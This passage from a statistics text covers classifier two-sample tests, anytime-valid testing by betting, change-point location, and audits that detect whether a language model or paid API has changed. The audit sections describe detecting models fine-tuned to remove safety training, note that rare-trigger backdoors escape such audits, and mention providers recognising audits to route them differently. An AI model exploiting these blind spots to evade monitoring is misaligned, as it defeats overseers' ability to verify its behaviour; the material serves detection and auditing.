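Repeating a test as data arrive breaks its guarantee on the false alarm rate. If nothing has changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. Comparisons that share records are correlated, so false alarms build up more slowly, but a two-sided 5% test run at 20 evenly spaced points on a growing dataset still gives at least one about 25% of the time. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.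 Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, point out that the usual classifier tests all have this problem.

The hospital could divide the 5% among the 20 looks and test at a level of 0.25% each time. Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025) warn in *Advanced Tutorial* that such corrections can make a test extremely weak. With 1,000 held-out records and a true accuracy of 54%, the standard C2ST's power at a single look drops from 81% to 39%. The hospital would also have to fix the number of looks in advance.

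### Testing by betting

A different kind of test lets analysts check the data as often as they like. It treats the null hypothesis as the claim that a game is fair and measures the evidence against that claim by how much money a bettor makes playing the game.

The hospital starts with a wealth of 1. In each round it takes one new record and one unused reference record and puts them in random order. The classifier guesses which is new, and the hospital stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on the guess. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − λ. After the bet, the classifier can train on both records.

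If nothing has changed, the random order makes every guess right with probability one half, however good the classifier is. The average multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose the hospital stops when its wealth reaches 20, or after N rounds if that comes first. Stopping early cannot change the average result of a fair game, so the expected wealth at the end is still 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability p, the expected wealth is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This holds for every N, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality.

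The wealth after any round is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Its reciprocal is a valid but conservative p-value, so a wealth of 12 gives a p-value of 0.083. A test with this guarantee at every moment is called *anytime-valid*. If money for data collection runs out, the hospital can draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if its wealth is at least 20U. With a wealth of 12, it would reject with probability 0.6. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) note in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* that this step adds power without affecting validity.

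### How long it takes to win

Suppose the patients have changed and the classifier guesses right in 54% of pairs. Since wealth multiplies, its logarithm grows by a steady average amount. With λ = 0.08, the average growth per pair is

0.54 × log(1.08) + 0.46 × log(0.92) ≈ 0.0032.

The hospital rejects when its log wealth reaches log(20) ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0/0.0032 ≈ 935 pairs on average. By an approximate calculation, half of all runs would finish within about 700 pairs, but 8% would take more than 2,000.

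After 960 guesses, enough to give the standard C2ST 80% power, the betting test has rejected in only about 66% of runs, because it has to stay valid whenever we check it. But if it has not yet rejected, we can keep testing as more data arrive without raising the false-positive rate above 5%, which we can't do with a fixed-sample test.

The best fixed stake is twice the amount by which the accuracy exceeds one half, which is 0.08 here. Betting half as much raises the average to about 1,250 pairs. Betting twice as much lowers the growth rate to just below zero, so the hospital may never reject.

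The hospital doesn't know the accuracy in advance, so it has to learn which stake to use. It can divide the starting wealth evenly among all stakes from 0 to 1 and add up the results. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, shows that after n rounds the log wealth from this method is at most log(n + 1) below that of the best fixed stake. The gap is usually smaller, but it still matters when the change is slight. In this example, I estimate that the even division would need roughly 1,700 pairs instead of 935.

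### Staking by confidence

A fixed stake ignores the classifier's confidence, so it wastes information in the same way as thresholding. Ramdas's bet uses the scores instead. If s(x) is the score of the reference record and s(y) the score of the new one, the wealth is multiplied by

4 × s(y) × (1 − s(x)).

If the classifier gives both records a score of one half, the multiplier is 1. The bet is valid because the expected multiplier is never more than 1 when nothing has changed. In that case it equals 4a(1 − a), where a is the average score of a random patient, because the two records are independent.

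In the earlier example of one measurement that rises by half a standard deviation, the ideal classifier picks the right record in 63.8% of pairs. With the best fixed stake, log wealth grows by 0.039 per pair, so rejection takes about 77 pairs. With Ramdas's bet, it grows by 0.061 per pair, so rejection takes about 49. The fixed stake needs 1.57 times as many pairs, the same factor as for thresholding earlier.

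Ramdas proves that no valid test can have a higher long-run growth rate than this bet with the ideal classifier. That rate is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture, which is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q. A real classifier's growth rate is lower by exactly its excess cross-entropy loss over the ideal classifier. Training a classifier to minimize cross-entropy, as is ordinarily done, therefore also maximizes the test's growth rate.

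The limit is higher when the hospital's reference records far outnumber its new ones. The best growth per new record then approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, here 0.125, and the hospital might need only about 24 new patients instead of 49.

Growth rates describe the long run, though, and a hospital may have to decide by the end of the month. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) assign less value to later rejections and look for the bets with the highest expected value. Assuming that the alternative is known exactly, they prove that the best bet depends only on the current time and wealth. With a hard deadline, the problem becomes an ordinary fixed-sample Neyman-Pearson test. A bettor with little wealth near the deadline should take more risk than is best for long-run growth, because ending with too little wealth to reject is no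 better than ending with none.

### Four versions

Betting with a classifier's probabilities predates these results. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 test by Lhéritier and Cazals that divides the known frequency of each record's label by the probability the classifier gave that label, then multiplies these ratios together as records arrive. The reciprocal of the product is a bettor's wealth. The bettor always stakes all of it according to the classifier's probabilities, which is risky while the classifier is still learning. Later versions differ mainly in how they limit that risk.

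**E-C2ST**, by Pandeva and colleagues, works in batches. It trains the classifier on all earlier batches. Then, for each new record, it multiplies the wealth by the probability the classifier gave to the record's true label, divided by that label's frequency in the new batch. Suppose 50 of the 90 records in the new batch are from this month, and the classifier gives a record a 0.6 probability of being from this month. The record contributes a factor of 0.6/0.556 = 1.08 if it is from this month and 0.4/0.444 = 0.90 if it is from last month. Because the test uses the batch's own frequencies, the analyst doesn't need to know the true proportions. To reduce losses from a poor classifier, the test mixes the classifier's probabilities with these frequencies, in the proportion that would have worked best on the previous batch.

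E-C2ST was compared with three fixed-sample classifier tests, in 100 runs per setting. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, with batches of 64, E-C2ST had less power than the others at small sample sizes but reached full power first. It also reached full power first on the blob data, where its type I error stayed below 5%. The comparison probably favours E-C2ST, because the fixed-sample tests held out only one seventh of the data, while the earlier results support holding out half.

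The test rejected after the fewest records with batches of 16 or 32. With batches of 128 it needed only three steps on the faces but used more records, and with batches of 8 it lost power on handwritten digits. Pandeva and colleagues attribute this loss to unstable training. The label frequencies in the denominator may also contribute, because they fit each batch's labels better than the true proportions do. When labels arrive at random, this lowers log wealth by about half a unit per batch, and the test needs three units to reject. A batch of one record could never increase the wealth, because its label has a frequency of 1.

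**Predictive tests by betting.** Podkopaev and Ramdas observe one record per round and choose its source by a fair coin toss. They rescale the classifier's score to a number g between −1 and 1, whose sign is the guess and whose size is the confidence. They multiply the wealth by 1 + λg if the record comes from the sample that positive values indicate, and by 1 − λg otherwise. An online learning rule sets λ between 0 and ½ from past results. The test eventually rejects if the classifier is better than chance on average, which is a much weaker requirement than convergence to the ideal scores.

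They tested this on two normal distributions with means up to 0.5 apart, with 500 runs for each of 20 distances. With an ideal classifier, staking everything on the probabilities worked best, and for small shifts capping the stake at ½ lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. When the classifier had to learn from the data, the adaptive stake did better, and its advantage was larger with a nearest-neighbour classifier. In 200 random orderings of 802 face photographs, their test and a kernel-based betting test both reached full power, but theirs needed fewer photographs.

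The test also stays valid if the distribution shared by both samples drifts over time, but permutation tests do not. This helps a hospital that compares two wards through a flu season, since both wards may change together. It doesn't help a hospital that compares this month with last month, because the drift is then the difference being tested.

*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with no separate stake. A network g gives each record a value between −½ and ½, and each pair (x, y) multiplies the wealth by 1 + g(x) − g(y). Training directly maximises the average logarithm of this multiplier, so the network learns how much to bet as well as what to bet on.

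On the blob data, this test and E-C2ST rejected soonest, followed by a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. A variant whose network saw both records of a pair together did poorly because it looked for correlations between records that were independent. Another experiment tested whether small, deliberate changes to photographs altered an image classifier's outputs. With little data, the standard C2ST had the most power. Among the betting tests, the deep test led until about 60% power, but Podkopaev and Ramdas's test reached full power first.

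These three tests need a steady supply of labelled records from both sources. The hospital can't bet on a reference record twice, because the classifier trains on it after the first bet and may have memorised it. With 1,000 old records, the betting stops after 1,000 pairs.

In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) avoid this by training the classifier only on stored data and then leaving it fixed. The stored data contain examples of the normal state, labelled 0, and of one or more alternatives. The test bets that the classifier will give each new record the most common label so far, rather than 0. It averages the wealth over all possible stakes.

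This bet is fair only if the classifier meets a separability condition: it must give records from each source their correct label more often than any other label. The other three tests control type I error with any classifier, but this test's validity depends on the classifier's quality. If the classifier labels 55% of ordinary patients "changed", the test will eventually reject even though nothing has changed.

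Hsu and Shekhar's first experiment used three similar ten-variable Gaussian distributions. Their classifier labelled records from the second alternative correctly 55.5% of the time and as the normal state 20.0% of the time. These rates imply that, with the best fixed stake, the test would reject at the 5% level after about 35 records. With photographs of aeroplanes as the normal state and birds as the alternative, the rates were 81.2% and 14%, which imply about 11 records. The actual test needs more because it has to learn the stake and the label. In 300 trials at each of ten levels, the average time to rejection followed the predicted curve, but they had scaled the curve to fit, so this checks only its shape.

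The guarantee can still hold when stored and new data differ somewhat. In the normal example, the smallest gap between the frequency of a correct label and that of the next most frequent label was 21 percentage points. The guarantee therefore holds as long as the mismatch changes the distribution of the classifier's labels by less than 10.5 percentage points in total variation distance.

| Test | What arrives in each round | How it sets the stake | What validity requires of the classifier |
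|---|---|---|---|
| E-C2ST | A batch of labelled records | Classifier's probabilities, mixed with label frequencies | Scores the batch before training on it |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | One labelled record, source chosen by coin toss | Confidence times a learned fraction | Scores the record before training on it |
| Deep anytime-valid test | A batch of pairs | Built into the network's output | Scores the batch before training on it |
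| Hsu and Shekhar | One unlabelled record | Average over all stakes | Gives each source its correct label most often |

### A change that comes late

The tests so far assume that the new records either differ from the start or never do. A change in the middle of the stream is harder to detect because the bettor loses money before the change. With a fixed stake of 0.08 and no change, log wealth falls by about 0.0032 per pair, so after 5,000 pairs it is typically about −16. If the classifier then starts guessing right 54% of the time, log wealth takes about 5,900 pairs to climb from −16 to 3, instead of the 935 it would take from zero. Adaptive stakes reduce this loss by shrinking when the bets stop making money.

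Hsu and Shekhar's change-detection version starts a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every record and raises an alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. The bettor who starts at the moment of change has no earlier losses to recover. With so many bettors, one will eventually reach 1/α by chance, so the method instead guarantees that, if nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α records. At α = 0.05 that is only 20 records, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month that accepts one false alarm in ten months needs α = 1/10,000. This raises the threshold for log wealth from 3.0 to 9.2, so detection takes about three times as long.

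### Finding when the change happened

An alarm shows the hospital that something has changed, but not when. *Random Forests for Change Point Detection* (2022), by Londschien, Bühlmann and Kovács, proposes a way to locate the change after the event, using the whole sequence of records. The method splits the sequence at a candidate point and trains a classifier to separate the records before it from those after it. The split's score is a classifier log-likelihood ratio. For each record, the probability the classifier gave to its true segment is divided by that segment's share of the records, and the log of the result is added to the score.

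Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records and tries a split after the 600th, leaving 400 in the later segment. If the classifier gives one of those 400 records a probability of 0.5 of belonging to the later segment, the record contributes log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 to the total. With a probability of 0.3, it contributes −0.29. If the split is near the real change, the total should be positive. With several changes, the same formula works with one class per segment.

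Training a classifier for each of the 999 possible splits would be slow, but a classifier trained with the split in the wrong place is still useful. If the change comes after record 600 and the trial split is at 500, the later segment is 20% old population and 80% new. The ratio of its density to the old one is 0.2 + 0.8 × q(x)/p(x), which increases with q(x)/p(x). With an ideal classifier, the log of this ratio is negative on average for records before the change and positive on average for records after it. The sum of these logs from a starting point to the end of the sequence therefore tends to peak when the starting point is near record 600. The hospital can then retrain with the split at the peak.

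Even an analyst who knew both distributions would typically misplace a shift of half a standard deviation by about 20 records, however long the sequence, because only the records near the change help to locate it. The best split also tends to look good when nothing has changed. To test whether there was a change at all, the hospital can shuffle the order of the records and repeat the whole search on each shuffled sequence, as it would repeat any tuning.

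### Auditing a language model

Anytime-valid tests can also check whether a language model has changed. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator who certified a model and can now see only its answers. The regulator sends each prompt to both the certified model and the current one. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and the betting network of the deep anytime-valid test tries to tell the two models' scores apart.

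An exact test would eventually detect any difference in scores, including harmless ones, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest difference that any network of the chosen type can produce between its average outputs on the two models' scores. If the distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where φ is the network and b and b′ are the two scores, is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is less than e^ε, dividing each multiplier by e^ε makes the bet valid again. At ε = 0.0038, this division lowers log wealth by 0.0038 per prompt, or 3.8 over 1,000 prompts, which is more than the 3.0 needed to reject. A model whose distance is only slightly above ε is therefore very hard to detect.

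They fine-tuned three small models (from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families) to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and ran the test with ε = 0. For Llama, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time, which means at most one in 24 repetitions for each model.

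The researchers then trained Llama on five groups of unrelated tasks, which raised its toxicity. To choose a tolerance, they changed only the original model's sampling settings and measured how far it moved, a distance of 0.0038. At low tolerances, the test detected all five altered models every time with 4,000 prompts. Detection rates fell as the researchers raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the distance to a version of Llama trained to refuse less.

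For one model, the test rejected in 3 of 24 repetitions at two tolerances, even though the model's estimated distance did not exceed them. Richter and colleagues put the chance of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The probability of three or more is 11.6%, so the result is even less surprising than they suggest. The distances were also estimates, so the true distance may have exceeded the tolerances.

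Another audit examined translation from English into Spanish and French. The tolerance of 0.0072 was the distance between Llama's scores with a simple prompt and with a prompt that included examples. The test compared Llama with Aya, a multilingual model whose average score was 0.297 against Llama's 0.168. It detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts.

These audits can detect only changes that affect the scores on the kinds of prompt the auditor sends. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only certain inputs trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers such a behaviour, an audit of 4,000 prompts would include a trigger only about a third of the time. A single prompt can at most double the bettor's wealth, so raising it from 1 to 20 would take at least five triggers.

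## What does a significant or a non-significant result mean in practice?

A hospital that keeps testing for long enough will almost certainly find a difference, because no two months have exactly the same mix of patients. Friedman warned in 2003 that null hypotheses are rarely exactly true, so these tests will nearly always reject them given enough data. He also noted that a verdict is a single bit of information about a dataset that may contain many millions of bits. The hospital can't tell from the verdict how large the difference is or whether it affects anyone's care.

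### How large is the difference?

Suppose the patients have changed so little that the classifier's true accuracy is 50.5%. By the power formula given earlier, the standard test detects the change 9% of the time with 1,000 held-out records, 94% of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million. The change is the same in all three cases, so the p-value mostly reflects how much data the hospital collected.

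The accuracy is a better guide to size because, once the hospital allows for luck, twice its excess over one half is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). In the running example, the classifier gets 540 of 1,000 records right. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/1,000) ≈ 0.0158, and the one-sided 95% lower limit for the accuracy is

0.54 − 1.645 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.514.

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that TV is at least 2 × 0.014 = 0.028, which means that the share of patients the classifier labels "this month" has grown by at least 2.8 percentage points. The best estimate of the growth is 8 points.

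| Held-out records | Accuracy | p-value | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.149 |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.5% | about 10⁻²³ | 0.008 |

The last row has by far the smallest p-value, but its bound on TV is less than a third of the first row's. The number of shuffles also limits how small a permutation p-value can be. With 80 shuffles, the minimum is 1/81, or about 0.012, which explains why Lu and colleagues got that same p-value for the two very different artificial datasets mentioned earlier.

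Lu and colleagues calculate the lower limit with Wilson's interval, which also gives 51.4% for the hospital. They prove a second bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation but is much looser. For the hospital, this bound only guarantees that TV is at least 0.003. Both limits apply to a single trained classifier, so the hospital can't train ten classifiers and report the highest bound.

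*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) derives a bound from any function that gives each record a number, so a classifier in the usual sense isn't required. Reducing records to one number can shrink the TV between two samples but never increase it, so a lower bound on the TV between the numbers also holds for the records. The bound also depends on the choice of standard error. In the earlier example with 25 infected patients among this month's 500, the accuracy was 52.5%, and the binomial formula puts its lower limit just below 50%, which gives no positive lower bound on TV. But the classifier labelled 5% of this month's patients "this month" and none of last month's, and a confidence limit for the gap between those two rates puts TV at about 0.03 or more.

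None of this gives an upper limit on the TV. Tao and colleagues show that the bound falls short of the true TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best possible one. In the earlier example with 100 variables, a classifier with 53% accuracy gives a bound of 0.06, although the true TV is about 0.20. An upper limit would often be more useful. If the hospital knew that the TV between the two months' records, including their outcomes, was at most 0.05, it would know that its risk model's error rate had changed by at most five percentage points, because TV limits the change in the probability of any event, including a wrong prediction. A classifier's accuracy can't provide such a limit, since a better classifier might find a larger difference.

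The AUC also bounds TV. For every possible cutoff, plot the share of this month's patients who score above it against the share of last month's who do. The area under this curve is the AUC, and a useless classifier gives the diagonal. For the ideal score, the curve rises above the diagonal by at most TV, so the area exceeds one half by at most TV. It reaches that height at one point, and because the ideal curve never bends upwards, it lies on or above the straight lines from that point to the two ends of the diagonal. The triangle they form with the diagonal has an area of TV/2. Therefore

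TV/2 ≤ AUC − ½ ≤ TV.

For the shift of half a standard deviation, TV is 0.197 and the ideal AUC is 0.638, so AUC − 1/2 is 0.138, which lies between TV/2 (0.099) and TV. With an imperfect classifier, only the right-hand inequality, AUC − 1/2 ≤ TV, is safe to use. The bounds from Chen and Lei mentioned earlier have factors of a quarter and a half because they use the integral of |p − q|, which is twice TV.

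Reporting the AUC with a confidence interval is good practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a classifier test to compare how a predictive model treats different groups of people, and gives the AUC, a 95% interval and a p-value for each pair of groups. It also includes a randomly assigned group, for which the AUC should be close to one half.

### Testing against a tolerance

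The hospital can decide in advance on the largest difference it is willing to ignore, δ, and test the null hypothesis that TV ≤ δ instead of P = Q. It rejects when the 95% lower limit for TV is above δ. With 540 correct answers out of 1,000, it would reject at δ = 0.02 but not at δ = 0.05. Rejecting at δ = 0.05 would take about 551 correct answers.

This deals with Friedman's objection, because more data no longer guarantee a rejection. If the true TV is below the tolerance δ, the test rejects at most 5% of the time, however many records there are. However, the test has less power against differences only a little larger than δ. If the classifier's true accuracy is 54%, a test of exact equality needs about 960 held-out records for 80% power, while a test with δ = 0.05 needs about 6,800. The tests by Chen and Lei and by Richter and colleagues, described earlier, use the same idea with other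 measures of distance.

Failing to reject doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) is below δ, for the same reason that failing to reject P = Q doesn't show that P and Q are equal.

The hard part is choosing the tolerance δ. The hospital could compare several pairs of ordinary months to see how large the differences usually are, then set δ at the upper end of that range. Lu and colleagues instead ignore a difference if the lower limit for accuracy is less than one percentage point above 50%, because with about 20,000 held-out records, one point is near the smallest excess they can distinguish from chance. They have already subtracted the noise once to get the lower limit, so the observed accuracy has to reach about 51.6% before they count a difference. They based this tolerance on their sample size, and a difference just above it could be harmless or serious for a self-driving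 car.

### Which differences count?

A test can correctly detect a difference that doesn't matter. If the hospital buys new thermometers that record two decimal places instead of one, a classifier can identify nearly all of this month's patients from the second decimal. The test then rejects with a tiny p-value and a TV close to 1, even though the patient population hasn't changed.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem with the image generators described earlier, whose checkerboard patterns revealed that the pictures were generated, whether they were good or bad. The comparison became useful when they replaced raw pixels with features from a network trained on many natural photographs.

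They suggest two further ways to compare generators when the classifier perfectly separates every generator's pictures from real ones. The analyst can limit the classifier's complexity, or use the area under its training curve as the statistic, so that a generator scores better if the classifier takes longer to tell its pictures apart. They also suggest a check for memorising. A good generator's pictures should be about as hard to distinguish from its training pictures as from fresh real ones.

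Features can hide a difference between P and Q, because records that differ only in what the features leave out become identical, but they can't create one. A rejection based on features therefore still shows that P and Q differ. A non-rejection applies only to what the features keep, which the analyst may have had little control over. The people who built the collection of photographs chose its labels, and the network learned whatever helped it to predict them. Features that ignore checkerboards may suit someone who wants natural-looking pictures, but not someone trying to detect fakes. Likewise, if the hospital ran its test on the output of its risk model, it would probably miss the new thermometers, but it would probably also miss a new infection that didn't change anyone's predicted risk.

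Researchers also use the accuracy to score generative models without testing a hypothesis. *Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) scores models that estimate which simulator parameters could have produced an observation. It trains a neural network to separate the model's draws from reference draws and averages the accuracy over five folds and ten datasets. It interprets 0.5 as indistinguishable and 1 as perfectly separable. The network's width grows with the number of simulator parameters, from 32 units for two to 128 for ten. Such scores are comparable only if the classifier and the sample sizes are the same, since either can change the accuracy even if the model does not change. A score of 0.5 means that this network found no difference. *Conformal C2ST* applies a formal test to the same kind of model.

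### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result may mean that the samples come from the same distribution, but it may also mean that the classifier was too weak, there were too few records, or the features left out what had changed. Friedman notes that when a test can't reject the null hypothesis, the analyst is unlikely to learn much else about the difference from samples of that size.

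The best way to judge a non-significant result is to introduce a known difference into the data and measure how often the test detects it. The hospital can take spare records from last month, alter some of them in a way that would matter clinically, and run the whole procedure, including training, to compare the altered records with the unaltered ones. If the test rejects in 160 of 200 such runs, its power against that change is about 80%, plus or minus six percentage points. A non-significant result on the real data is then reasonable evidence against a change of that kind and size, but not against other kinds.

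Small groups are hard to detect. If a fraction f of this month's patients come from a different population and the rest are unchanged, TV is at most f, so even a perfect classifier has an accuracy of at most ½ + f/2. The standard test then needs about 620 held-out records for 80% power when f is 10%, about 2,500 when it is 5%, and about 62,000 when it is 1%. (With a perfect classifier, Fisher's exact test would need far fewer, as in the example of the infected patients.)

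*You've Changed* (2025) plants differences this way in text by replacing a fraction of one language model's outputs with another's. This also imitates a provider switching models while the auditor is still collecting answers.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared how well different tests detect shifts in an image classifier's inputs. They altered sets of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) by adding noise, rotating or enlarging images, removing images of one class, or making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. The changes usually affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% level, averaged over five random splits of the data.

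| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to separate old from new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| One test per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| The deployed model's predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| The deployed model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

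The trained classifier did worse than testing each pixel separately at every sample size. It had to learn which features matter from half of the new images, while the deployed model had already learned this from at least 40,000 labelled images. The best method overall was to run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the deployed model's ten class probabilities and correct for the number of tests. Using only the model's predicted class lowered the detection rate at 100 images from 47% to 22%. This is consistent with the earlier results on thresholding, although the statistical test also changed.

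These results partly reflect the experiment's design. The trained classifier was tested on its accuracy with a two-sided binomial test, and both choices reduced its power. No method came close to a 100% detection rate because some of the planted shifts were tiny. With 10,000 images, the best method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

### Where do the samples differ?

Friedman recommends treating a rejection as a signal to examine the data further. He favours decision trees for this because they give simple rules, such as a temperature above 38 and a pulse below 70, that identify records far more common in one sample than in the other. He considers neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods unsuitable here because they produce little that a person can interpret.

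To look for the source of a difference, an analyst can rank the held-out records by any classifier's scores and inspect the ones at the top. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. Many of the highest-scoring images were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

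Lopez-Paz and Oquab also examined how their classifiers told samples apart. The scores of a classifier trained to separate a normal distribution from a Student's t-distribution showed that the distributions differed most at their peaks. A network trained on photographs of positive and negative facial expressions relied on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips, consistent with the results of an earlier kernel method.

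A score shows the hospital which patients are more common this month, but not why. If temperature and pulse rise together, a tree may split on pulse alone, even if only the change in temperature matters. When the difference between the months is small, even the highest-scoring records include patients from both. With a shift of half a standard deviation, a reading of 3 has a score of about 0.80, so about one in five such patients in a balanced pool comes from last month. The records must be held out from training.

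Rabanser and colleagues use the same ranking to judge whether a shift is harmful. They obtain correct labels for the new images with the highest scores and measure the deployed model's accuracy on them. If it is much lower than on the original data, they call the shift harmful. This requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The drop in accuracy overstates the average damage because the labelled images are the most altered ones, but that makes it a useful warning.

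Some of the shifts that the tests detected were harmful and others were not. A moderate rotation and enlargement of the digits reduced the model's accuracy, so that shift was harmful. In a collection of photographs of 100 objects, the researchers put views from one side in the first sample and views from the other side in the second. The tests detected the difference, but the model was no less accurate, so this shift was harmless, as was the one with the leaning sixes.

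### Road tests in different weeks and regions

Lu and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, published in August 2026, combines several of these steps. Their main dataset had about 177,000 10-to-15-second recordings of other vehicles cutting in front of the car. A network condensed each recording into 64 numbers, and a small neural network then predicted which of two sets each recording came from. The driving software was the same in both sets, so any difference should come mostly from the traffic and roads.

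Recordings from different weeks in the same region gave an accuracy of 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Recordings from different regions in the same week gave 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The estimates of TV are 0.067 and 0.330, respectively. An engineer who tested two software versions in different regions would therefore have good reason not to attribute the whole difference between their records to the software.

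The method looks for local differences only when the lower limit for accuracy is between 51% and 60%, because above that nearly every part of the data differs. For the weekly comparison, it averages the scores of each recording's nearest neighbours and counts how many neighbours come from each week. It then uses a binomial test, corrected for the number of tests, to check whether the counts are more uneven than chance would explain. The regions it found contained more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down.

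The researchers then reweighted the recordings in these regions to match a later week and estimated how often passengers would have an uncomfortable ride. The estimates were within 1.0% and 0.5% of the true rates for two later periods. This correction assumes that recordings with the same 64 numbers have the same discomfort rate in both weeks.

The choice of features affected the local results much more than the global ones. With four ways of condensing the recordings, the accuracy stayed between 53.9% and 55.8%, and the test rejected every time. But with 10 numbers per recording, the regions hardly overlapped with those found using 64, and with 128 the method found no regions at all. The corrected estimates with 10 and 64 numbers had almost the same error. The overall difference is therefore well supported, but a list of regions from a single choice of features is only a lead. The inputs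 also covered only vehicle movements and road layout, so a change in lighting would show up only if it altered how people drove.

### Has a language model changed?

Many companies sell access to language models that their customers can't inspect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises, perhaps for only some requests. A customer can treat this as a two-sample problem by comparing the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Most published checks of this kind do not use a classifier.

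*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a kernel test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that hid a watermark in their output or stored their parameters with less precision. It could also detect brief extra training on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia.

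The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel based on whether an answer passes an automatic check would detect only changes in accuracy. A kernel based on whether two answers are identical can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical answers. Gao and colleagues' kernel had little power to detect a mild reduction in precision (fp16).

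They then tested 31 services from nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since fp16 is common practice, they accepted a service if its answers matched either the full-precision model or the fp16 version, and rejected it only if both tests did. This keeps the type I error rate at the chosen level, because one of the two comparisons has a true null hypothesis whenever the service is acceptable. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services, and each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company didn't see the results before publication.)

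Gao and colleagues also report that the MMD between Perplexity's version of one small Llama model and the original was 0.03, about the same as between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Comparisons with known differences like this make an MMD easier to interpret. But the MMD was only moderately related to quality, and explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services on programming tasks. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy because both were nearly always wrong, in different ways.

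Later checks vary in what they compare.

| Check | What it compares | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole answers | Kernel test |
| *You've Changed* | Numerical summaries of each text | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) | The rank of each answer among answers from a local copy | Test of whether the ranks are uniform |
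| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) | The average log-probability of each possible first token | Permutation test |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) | Which tokens the model can produce | Test for mismatched sets of tokens |
| *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) | The score of a single reply | Classifier |

The rank-based test is closely related to the uniform conformal test described earlier. It needs only one answer per prompt from the paid service, and its prompts look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't recognise an audit and send it to the real model. The audit by Richter and colleagues is closer to a classifier test because it trains a network to distinguish two models' scores.

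The null hypotheses differ too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* tests whether the model's parameters have not changed at all. That suits a researcher who needs a fixed model for reproducible experiments, but a customer who only wants answers of the same quality would get alarms about harmless updates.

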